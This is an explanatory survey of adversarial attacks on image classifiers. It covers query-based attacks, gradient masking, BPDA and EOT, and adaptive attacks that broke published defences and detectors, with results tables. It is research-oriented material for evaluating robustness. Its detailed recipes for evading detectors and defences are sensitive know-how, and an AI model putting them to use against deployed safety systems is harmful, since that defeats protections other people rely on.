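The table gives the median L2 length of the changes found by untargeted attacks on two undefended networks.

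| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump typically changes a CIFAR-10 image by much less than the common L2 budget of 0.5. Under the L∞ norm, about 70% of its CIFAR-10 examples were within 8/255 after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate. Targeted attacks are much harder. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median L∞ change was 0.007 for untargeted attacks and 0.091 for targeted ones.

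Ilyas and colleagues used another method for targeted attacks from labels alone. They added random noise to an image many times, used the share of noisy copies that kept the target label as a stand-in for that label's score, and ran NES on this estimate. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $6,500 with labels alone, compared with $22 for NES with full scores.

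Later label-only attacks need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares pairs of search directions at an approximate distance to the boundary, and reports significantly outperforming four leading decision-based attacks on six ImageNet networks. An attacker may therefore need fewer queries than the 2018 and 2019 counts suggest.

### DeepSearch, a fuzzer that follows the scores

*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) describes its tool as a fuzzer, but the tool is also a score-based attack. For each pixel value, it compares the highest and lowest settings that the L∞ budget allows and chooses the one that brings the image closer to the decision boundary, then applies all these choices together. For a linear two-class classifier, this finds the most damaging change within the budget, with one query per value. For a real network, the tool treats the classifier as linear within the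 small allowed region and repeats the procedure from the new image if the network still classifies it correctly.

One query per value is too many for large images, so DeepSearch changes whole blocks of neighbouring pixels together. It starts with 4-by-4 blocks on CIFAR-10 and 32-by-32 blocks on ImageNet. If a pass over all the blocks doesn't change the label, DeepSearch splits each block into four and tries again. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, grouping pixels cut the average number of queries from 2,292 to 963 without changing the success rate.

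Once DeepSearch finds an adversarial example, it tries to shrink the change to the image. It uses binary search to find the smallest budget at which the image is still misclassified after its changes are cut back to fit. It then searches for a different adversarial example within that smaller budget, and stops when it can't find one.

Zhang's team ran DeepSearch and four other black-box attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table compares DeepSearch with NES and with the Parsimonious attack, its closest rival, which also changes pixels in blocks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the defended networks are adversarially trained. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

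| Network | DeepSearch | Parsimonious | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, undefended | 100%, 229 | 100%, 337 | 62.4%, 2,157 |
| SVHN, defended | 83.1%, 1,808 | 78.9%, 2,174 | 40.5%, 5,574 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 100%, 247 | 100%, 339 | 52.8%, 1,360 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 47.7%, 963 | 47.4%, 1,228 | 30.1%, 4,408 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 99.3%, 561 | 98.3%, 660 | 90.3%, 2,300 |

The defended CIFAR-10 network was released by Mądry's team. If it is the version with 87.14% clean accuracy that Croce and Hein attacked, its robust accuracy is about 45.6% under DeepSearch, compared with 44.28% under targeted Auto-PGD. The choice of 1,000 test images could account for this small difference. A fuzzer that uses the margin as feedback can thus come close to a strong white-box attack.

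Zhang and colleagues also report that without such guidance, random fuzzing often finds no adversarial examples even after a huge number of queries. Their tables don't include random fuzzing, but the claim is consistent with the linear calculation and Sutton's experiments.

Testers still use unguided search for other purposes. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan (2025) draw random points at a fixed L2 distance from many labelled images and run the network on each point. They count the misclassified points and the distinct kinds of error, such as cats classified as dogs. They discard any point within that distance of two images with different labels, because its correct label is uncertain. This method can show which classes a network confuses under noise, but like other random testing, it can't measure robust accuracy for images.

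### Rotations and shifts

Random search does much better when the attacker can only rotate and shift the image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. Each change has three parameters: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift.

They compared three attacks. The first tried ten random transformations and kept the most damaging. The second started from a random transformation and took 200 gradient steps in the three parameters. The third tried every point on a grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles, or 775 transformations. The table shows the accuracy of normally trained networks.

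| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random transformation. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images and found many low local maxima, with large flat regions on MNIST. A gradient attack stops when it reaches a nearby local maximum. In pixel space it can usually keep increasing the loss, because some of the thousands of directions still raise it, but here it can change only the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts.

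Random trials work because harmful transformations are common. Most images had only a few on the grid, but for a significant fraction of images, at least 20% of the transformations on the grid caused an error. At a rate of 20%, ten random trials have an 89% chance of finding at least one. For CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested on images with a black border wide enough to keep rotation from cutting off the corners, grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6%, so lost corners aren't the main cause of the errors.

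*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most adversarial rotations and shifts. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further, which suggests that the coarser grid misses few adversarial ones. A grid search that finds no adversarial example is therefore fairly good evidence of robustness to rotations and shifts. Grid search is impractical for pixel changes, because trying just two settings for each value of a CIFAR-10 image would take 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, runs.

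Training on random transformations can also help more than training on random pixel noise does. It raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Random training can therefore miss the transformations that cause errors, even when those transformations have few parameters.

### Dimensions and feedback matter more than the name

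How well a search works depends mostly on how many numbers it can vary and how much each run reveals about the margin. A tester can try nearly every combination of three numbers without feedback, but a search over thousands depends on it. A backward pass gives the margin's slope with respect to every value at once, a score shows the effect of one change, and a label shows only which side of the decision boundary the input is on. Code coverage reveals almost nothing about the margin, and neuron coverage is an unreliable guide.

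The label "fuzzing" is less informative, because a black-box attack can work much like a fuzzer. Square Attack mutates an input at random and keeps the mutations that reduce the margin, so its loop is closer to AFL's than to PGD's. Replacing AFL's coverage check with a check for a smaller margin, and its byte mutations with pixel changes within the perturbation budget, would produce a score-based attack.

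The table compares the methods on image classifiers, except where it mentions programs.

| Method | Information used | Typical cost per image | Faults found | What a failed search means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fuzzing | Whether each input causes a failure | One run per try; ten tries may be enough for rotations, but 10²⁸ may not be for pixels | Crashes in programs; common errors under noise or rotation | Failures are rare among the random changes tried; an attacker may still find one easily |
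| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Code branches or neuron activations reached | Often many thousands of runs | Crashes in programs; numerical errors; disagreements between versions of a network | The search found no fault in the behaviour it reached; this is weak evidence about small adversarial changes |
| Gradient-based attack | The model's weights, through the input gradient | From one forward and backward pass (FGSM) to about 16,000 of each (Carlini-Wagner) | Adversarial examples within the budget | The model may be robust, or the gradients, loss or settings may have misled the attack |
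| Score-based attack | The target's score for each class | Tens to thousands of queries on undefended networks; up to a million in thorough tests of defended ones | Adversarial examples, even where gradients are useless | The model may be robust, or the attack may have needed more queries |
| Decision-based attack | The target's predicted label | About 1,000 to more than a million queries | Adversarial examples, even where scores are hidden | The attack may have run out of queries before it got close enough to the original image |
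| Transfer attack | The gradients of a substitute model | Few or no queries to the target, plus the cost of training or obtaining a substitute | Weaknesses that the target shares with the substitute | Very little, because the two models may simply have different weaknesses |

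## How can a model hide its weakness from gradient-based attacks?

A gradient-based attack follows the gradient to search for adversarial examples. If the gradient it computes is zero, random or misleading, the attack can fail even when adversarial examples lie well within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes a vulnerable model look robust.

Suppose the linear classifier from earlier, with 3,072 weights of +1 or −1 and a margin of 20, now rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the levels are 17 brightness steps apart, so if the original values are spread evenly between them, a change of 8 steps moves 8 in every 17 values to the next level, 17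 steps away. The average change is still 8 steps per value, so an attacker who knows the right directions can lower the margin by about 96, the same as without rounding.

### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of masking:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong. Rounding causes them, as do JPEG compression and numerical errors.
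- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random on every run. One gradient then describes only one of many versions of the classifier.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that adjusts an image over many steps before classifying it. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰. If each step doubles it, it grows by the same factor.

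They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. Some designers want this effect. For example, Uesato and colleagues cite a group who argued that combining non-differentiable steps with randomness could be a useful defence. Masking can also arise by accident from training or computer arithmetic, in which case the tester cannot tell from the model's design that it is present.

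### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is an early defence that seemed to stop almost every attack. It divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, typically T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities it gives to each class.
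3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The change of temperature between steps 3 and 4 stopped the attacks, not the use of probabilities instead of hard labels in training. Training on probabilities was meant to reduce overfitting, and with it the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

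Suppose that during training, after the logits are divided by 100, the true class's logit is 10 higher than the next highest. The second class then has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%. The gap before division is 1,000, so at T = 1, where the logits are left unscaled, the second class's probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

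The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is pᵢ for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the true class, where p is the predicted probability. When the probability is 0 for every wrong class and 1 for the true class, all these derivatives are exactly zero, and so is the input gradient. But the decision boundary hasn't moved, because rescaling the logits doesn't change any label.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* confirmed that the logits grow roughly as expected. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

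The defence's developers had tested it with an attack that follows the gradients of the output probabilities, and these gradients vanish for the same reason. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood FGSM.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They shrank the inputs to the softmax, made two other small changes and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their later attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* avoids the softmax. Its loss compares logits, so multiplying them by 100 makes the gradient 100 times larger without changing its direction. The attack succeeded on 100% of images,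 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Distillation slightly increased the mean L2 change needed to reach a random wrong label, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But reaching the easiest wrong label on the distilled CIFAR-10 network took a mean change of only 0.36, which is within the common budget of 0.5.

Dividing the logits by T before the softmax made Szegedy's L-BFGS attack work again, but FGSM still failed, for reasons that remain unexplained.

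### Three ways around a broken gradient

Many defences put a processing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the label comes from f(g(x)). If g is JPEG compression, for instance, the image looks much the same afterwards, but the attacker can't differentiate through the compression. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this situation:

1. Run the image through the real g and then through f, and compute the loss.
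2. Propagate the gradient backwards through f as usual.
3. At g, use the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly. When g(x) ≈ x, the identity function will do, so the gradient passes through unchanged.
4. Take a PGD step and repeat from step 1.

In the rounding example, this recovers the original weights exactly, and a single signed step changes the label. In general, BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so it often needs more iterations than an attack with true gradients.

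The attack should use the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another, presumably because it was then optimising the image for a classifier that differed meaningfully from the real one.

Randomised defences call for a different method, expectation over transformation (EOT). If a defence transforms the image with a randomly chosen t, a step that works for one t may fail for the next. The attacker therefore maximises the average loss, using the fact that

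∇ E[L(f(t(x)))] = E[∇L(f(t(x)))],

where E is the average over the defence's random choices. At each iteration the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows their mean. Independent noise in a mean of ten gradients is about a third as large as in one, while any direction they share survives. The attacker has to know the distribution of the random choices, but not which one the defence will make on the day.

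Reparameterisation deals with long optimisation loops. Suppose such a loop, g, leaves certain images unchanged, and the attacker has a smooth function h that produces only those images. Then g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker sets x = h(z) and searches over z. The defended classifier's output, f(g(x)), is then equal to f(h(z)), whose gradient doesn't involve the loop.

### The defences at ICLR 2018

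Athalye and colleagues tried these attacks on the defenses in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, under the threat model each paper had chosen.

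The table gives claimed and measured accuracy under attack for four of the seven. The L∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defence | Images and budget | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, small L2 change | over 60% | 0% |
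| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding jumps from one row to the next, its developers trained and tested the network with a special attack for discrete inputs. BPDA replaces the jumps with ramps on the backward pass, and it cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 30%. Training against the weaker discrete attack had left the network less robust than ordinary adversarial training without the encoding, for which Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy.

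The random resizing defence enlarges a 299-by-299 image to one of 32 sizes and pads it to 331 by 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its developers attacked 21 fixed patterns at once and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) only has to sample the patterns, and it reduced accuracy to zero even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

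The input transformations included JPEG compression and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. Quilting is random and non-differentiable, so the attack on it combined EOT with BPDA. PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to move each input towards a more probable image.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack averaged ten gradients per step. The sixth method to be broken, a detector that its developers hadn't intended as a defence, was left with 5% accuracy.

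The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Reparameterisation found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would return these unchanged, but the real version searches imperfectly, and its errors spoil many of them. BPDA lowered accuracy on MNIST to 55%.

Only two of the nine claims held up, and both defences were forms of adversarial training. The papers come from one conference in one year, so they can't show how common masking is today. But each successful attack is conclusive evidence against the robustness claim for the defence it broke.

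### Attacks that don't use the gradient

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a different way that same year. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured using that attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack can't find.

Their main tool was the score-based attack SPSA. In the rounding example, SPSA's random changes, if they are large enough, move many pixel values to a new level and change the margin, although the exact gradient is zero. On ImageNet at 2/255, JPEG compression kept 15% accuracy under a transfer attack but 0% under SPSA. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PixelDefend kept 75% under a transfer attack but only 10% under SPSA, close to the 9% under BPDA. Because BPDA and SPSA work so differently, this agreement makes it unlikely that either result depends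 on a quirk of the attack.

SPSA needs many queries, and PixelDefend is slow to run. Uesato and colleagues warn that the attack could therefore miss some adversarial examples that a longer search would find.

### Logit pairing

A model can mask its gradients without a rounding step or randomness. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed adding a penalty to the training loss when an image and its adversarial version get different logits. It claimed the best white-box accuracy on ImageNet at the time, 27.9% under targeted attack at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

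In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model with plain PGD. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label on 98.6% of images. They found that the loss around an image was sometimes bumpier than in an undefended network, which slowed PGD down. The method's developers told them that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the 27.9% and 0.6% figures don't describe exactly the same network.

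*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) also examines two variants that need less computation because they train without adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of unmodified images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 MNIST images at an L∞ budget of 0.3.

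| Training method | SPSA | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 94.4% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 92.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The attack in the last column takes up to two million gradient steps per image. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example, and the rest got stuck at poor local maxima. A single run of SPSA, a gradient-free attack, also got stuck, giving logit squeezing an apparent robust accuracy of 54%. Gradient-free attacks can therefore miss masking when the loss surface is bumpy instead of flat.

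Adversarial logit pairing does better in this test, but only slightly better than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the better of two versions of adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues do not determine whether this small gain is real or the result of more distortion of the loss.

### Training on single-step examples

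Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it runs an attack on every training image. Using FGSM in place of PGD reduces that computation, since FGSM needs only one gradient per image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that one ImageNet network trained with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 86.2% of FGSM examples. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is always within the attack's budget, so the 86.2% must overstate the network's robustness.

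The paper attributes this to "label leaking". FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the network seems to learn to infer the label from the resulting pattern.

Networks like this lose their accuracy under a multi-step attack such as PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255, its accuracy was 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

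*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains why adversarial training can produce a model that hides its weakness. The training is supposed to minimise the highest loss within the budget, but the single-step version minimises the loss at whatever point FGSM reaches. Training can lower that loss by making the network robust, or by bending the loss near each image so that FGSM reaches a harmless point while worse ones remain within the budget. In the paper's experiments, even undefended networks easily classified FGSM examples made against networks trained this way, so training had weakened the attack itself.

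*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), one of the two ICLR papers whose claims held up, measured the bending. For budgets of roughly 1 to 4 brightness steps, the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM example were slightly negatively correlated, so moving in the FGSM direction could lower the loss. The slope of the one-variable margin 0.2 − x + x² also reverses partway through the step.

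Single-step training can still work if it is modified. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that starting each step from a random point near the image largely prevents the problem, probably because the network would then have to distort its loss around every possible starting point. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) instead adds penalties to the training loss and reports robustness to both single-step and multi-step attacks.

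Training on multi-step examples doesn't always prevent gradient masking either. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites 2025 work by Li and others that found masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under some choices of batch size, learning rate and other settings.

### Rounding errors in ordinary networks

The arithmetic that protected defensive distillation can also mask gradients in networks with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. This is an easy task with two classes, and the networks became extremely confident. For one filled bubble, a ResNet-20 network gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class therefore had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero, so the gradient was also zero. A similar-looking bubble with logits of 18.5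 and −18.1 had a usable gradient.

A version trained on a set that included ambiguous marks kept 30.4% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss at a budget of 8/255, and 64.4% at 255/255. The second figure cannot reflect real robustness, because a budget of 255/255 lets the attacker turn any image into any other. With a loss based on the difference between the two logits, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% at every budget from 4/255 up.

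Another ResNet-20, trained only on clear marks, kept 100% accuracy at every budget when the attack used cross-entropy. With the logit loss, its accuracy stayed at 100% at 8/255 but fell to 92.1% at 32/255 and 0% at 255/255. So a network can have masked gradients and still be hard to attack within a small budget.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports the same warning sign among defences that compress images before classifying them. All except Hyperprior failed under 400 steps of PGD with a large budget, and the paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

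Rounding can distort a gradient well before the gradient reaches zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the nearest rival's by about 17, but the rival's probability stays above zero until the lead is at least about 87. When the lead is between those values, the computed gradient still includes the term that raises the rival's logit but not the one that lowers the true class's.

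Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rescale the logits before each attack step by a factor they derive to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. In 100-step PGD attacks at 8/255, the rescaled loss gave robust accuracy about two to three points lower than plain cross-entropy did on most of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested. On one defence, neural level sets, robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.12% with the rescaled loss.

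The large drop looks like masking, and the ordinary CW loss exposes it just as well, with 40.07%. The smaller drops are harder to interpret because rescaling the logits also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which can make an attack stronger even when rounding isn't a problem.

Researchers still publish defences that work only against attacks using the cross-entropy loss. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a training method that masks parts of the input. The trained network strongly resists standard gradient attacks, but its accuracy is near zero under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The paper reports this and adds a penalty on the logits, which brings accuracy under that attack close to the 42.27% of a network trained with TRADES. Logit squeezing also penalised logits, and attacks needed thousands of restarts to show that its robustness was illusory,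 so the repaired method needs a similarly thorough attack before its score can be trusted.

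## Why must an attack be redesigned for each defence?

An attack on an ordinary classifier optimises one quantity, the margin. A defended system's decision may depend on something else, because the system may clean the image before classifying it, refuse to label suspicious inputs or take a vote among several networks. An attack that ignores these steps can fail even when adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget and every gradient it computes is correct.

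Testers therefore need adaptive attacks. The designer of an adaptive attack knows everything about the defence and makes the attack optimise the quantity that determines the whole system's decision.

### Fooling a classifier and a detector at once

A detector is a second test that flags inputs as adversarial, and the system then refuses to label them. To beat it, an attacker needs a change within the budget that makes the classifier give a wrong label without the detector flagging the image. An attack on the classifier alone is designed only to produce the wrong label. A detector can catch nearly all the images it produces by picking up some trace that attack leaves.

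*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studied ten detection methods from seven papers. One method, by Gong and others, trains a network to tell adversarial images from clean ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of the images that the Carlini-Wagner attack produced to fool the classifier alone.

They then combined the two conditions into one objective. Let Z(x)₁ to Z(x)_N be the classifier's logits, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. They defined N + 1 new scores:

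G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each of the N real classes,

G(x)_(N+1) = (D(x) + 1) × maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ.

The extra class means "flagged". If the highest logit is 8, the extra class scores 12 and wins when D(x) is 0.5, but scores 4 and loses to the classifier's own label when D(x) is −0.5. Therefore, if G gives an image a wrong label from the N real classes, the image is both misclassified and unflagged, and the attacker can run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on G as if it were a single network. The attack succeeded every time, and the mean L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

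The multiplication keeps the extra score on the same scale as the logits. The attack uses one constant to balance misclassification against the size of the change to the input, and if part of the objective varies by several orders of magnitude, no value of the constant works well.

This problem weakened Carlini and Wagner's first attack on another detector, by Feinman and others. That detector uses dropout: it runs the network on an image many times, each time with different neurons switched off at random, and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner put this variation into G in place of D, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The variation depends on probabilities instead of logits, so its size changed too much for the attack to optimise it.

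They replaced the objective with the average loss over several fixed versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off. If every version gives an image the attacker's label, the outputs vary little, so the attack needs no separate term for the detector. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector caught most attacks by someone who knew exactly how it worked.

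Still, the second attack needed much larger changes. On CIFAR-10 the mean L2 change rose about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner say people could not see changes of that size, but 1.1 is more than twice the common budget of 0.5. The detector may therefore offer some protection at that budget, at least against an attacker who wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken.

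Other detectors relied on peculiarities of the dataset. One checked for unusual values in the directions along which clean images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of a handwritten digit are nearly always exactly zero, and attacks tended to change them. An attacker can evade it by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared. Another detector, which compared an image's internal features with those of the training images, also worked only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original images.

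### Thirteen defences that fell in 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-evaluated thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Most had already faced attacks meant to be adaptive, but the researchers circumvented all thirteen with better attacks that used only well-known techniques. The teams behind twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

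The table shows six of them on CIFAR-10. The L∞ budget is about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Mistake in the original test | Defence | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after re-evaluation | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on useless gradients | k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points |
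| Left unstable arithmetic in place | Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removed a sigmoid and a logarithm, changed the loss and targeted each wrong class |
| Stopped too early | Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Took larger and many more steps, then added a different kind of attack |
| Averaged the results of failed attacks | Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Computed gradients through the whole defence |
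| Ignored the defence's randomness | ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Averaged the gradient over 40 random choices |
| Optimised the wrong objective | Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Targeted each wrong class separately |

The ensemble diversity defence trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing on the probabilities of the incorrect classes. The defence should not hide gradients, but its developers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when the attack was run three times per image. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that, like the Boundary Attack, starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the images still classified correctly lowered accuracy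 to 0%.

Mixup inference blends the input with other images at random and averages the logits. Its developers tested it by running PGD several times and averaging the changes it found, although each run was ineffective. A single attack that computed the gradient through the blending at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the defence had 42.5% accuracy under attack, so the blending added almost no robustness.

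Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks. It trains one detector per class on adversarial examples. In one version, a classifier chooses a label and the system accepts the image only if that label's detector gives it a high enough score. The developers' attack first made the classifier mislabel the image, then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. But if the classifier labels a cat as a truck, raising the dog detector's score uses up part of the allowed perturbation without helping the attack.

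The new attack picks one wrong class, makes the classifier choose it and then raises only the score of that class's detector. It repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the best result. This lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images. The table shows the other version of the defence, which has no separate classifier and takes its label from the detector with the highest score.

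A higher value of the objective should always mean that the attack is closer to success. In the version without a separate classifier, the developers' attack could have raised every detector's score by the same amount, improving the objective without changing the label. A perfect optimiser would have done no better with this objective, so more steps and restarts can't fix the mistake.

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack fail for opposite reasons against "The Odds are Odd", a detector that adds random noise to an image and flags it if the predicted class's lead over another class shrinks too much. The detector catches PGD because PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead, which leaves an abnormally large lead for the noise to reduce. It catches the Carlini-Wagner attack because that attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise wipes out the lead.

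An attacker needs an image between these extremes, and clean images provide a model. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image x_c of another class and minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_c)‖₂²,

where Z lists all the logits. The altered image then gets the wrong label with a normal degree of confidence. The developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. This attack lowered it to 17%, and averaging the objective over random noise lowered it to zero.

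### Mistakes in the evaluation code

An attack with a correct objective can still fail because of a programming error. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* describes a detector that requires an image's label to be stable under random noise but easy to change with a gradient attack, as ordinary images' labels are. When its developers tested the classifier using PGD with a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with a loss based on logits. Tramèr and colleagues found such a large gap suspicious and read the code.

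The attack used the raw gradient, whereas L∞ PGD normally uses only its sign. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient can be around 10⁻⁵ when the classifier is confident, so the attack barely changed the image. The detector used the same code to count the steps needed to change an image's label.

The successful attack was simple. It used standard PGD to make a confidently misclassified image, then ran a binary search along the line between that image and the original to find a point that passed both of the detector's tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

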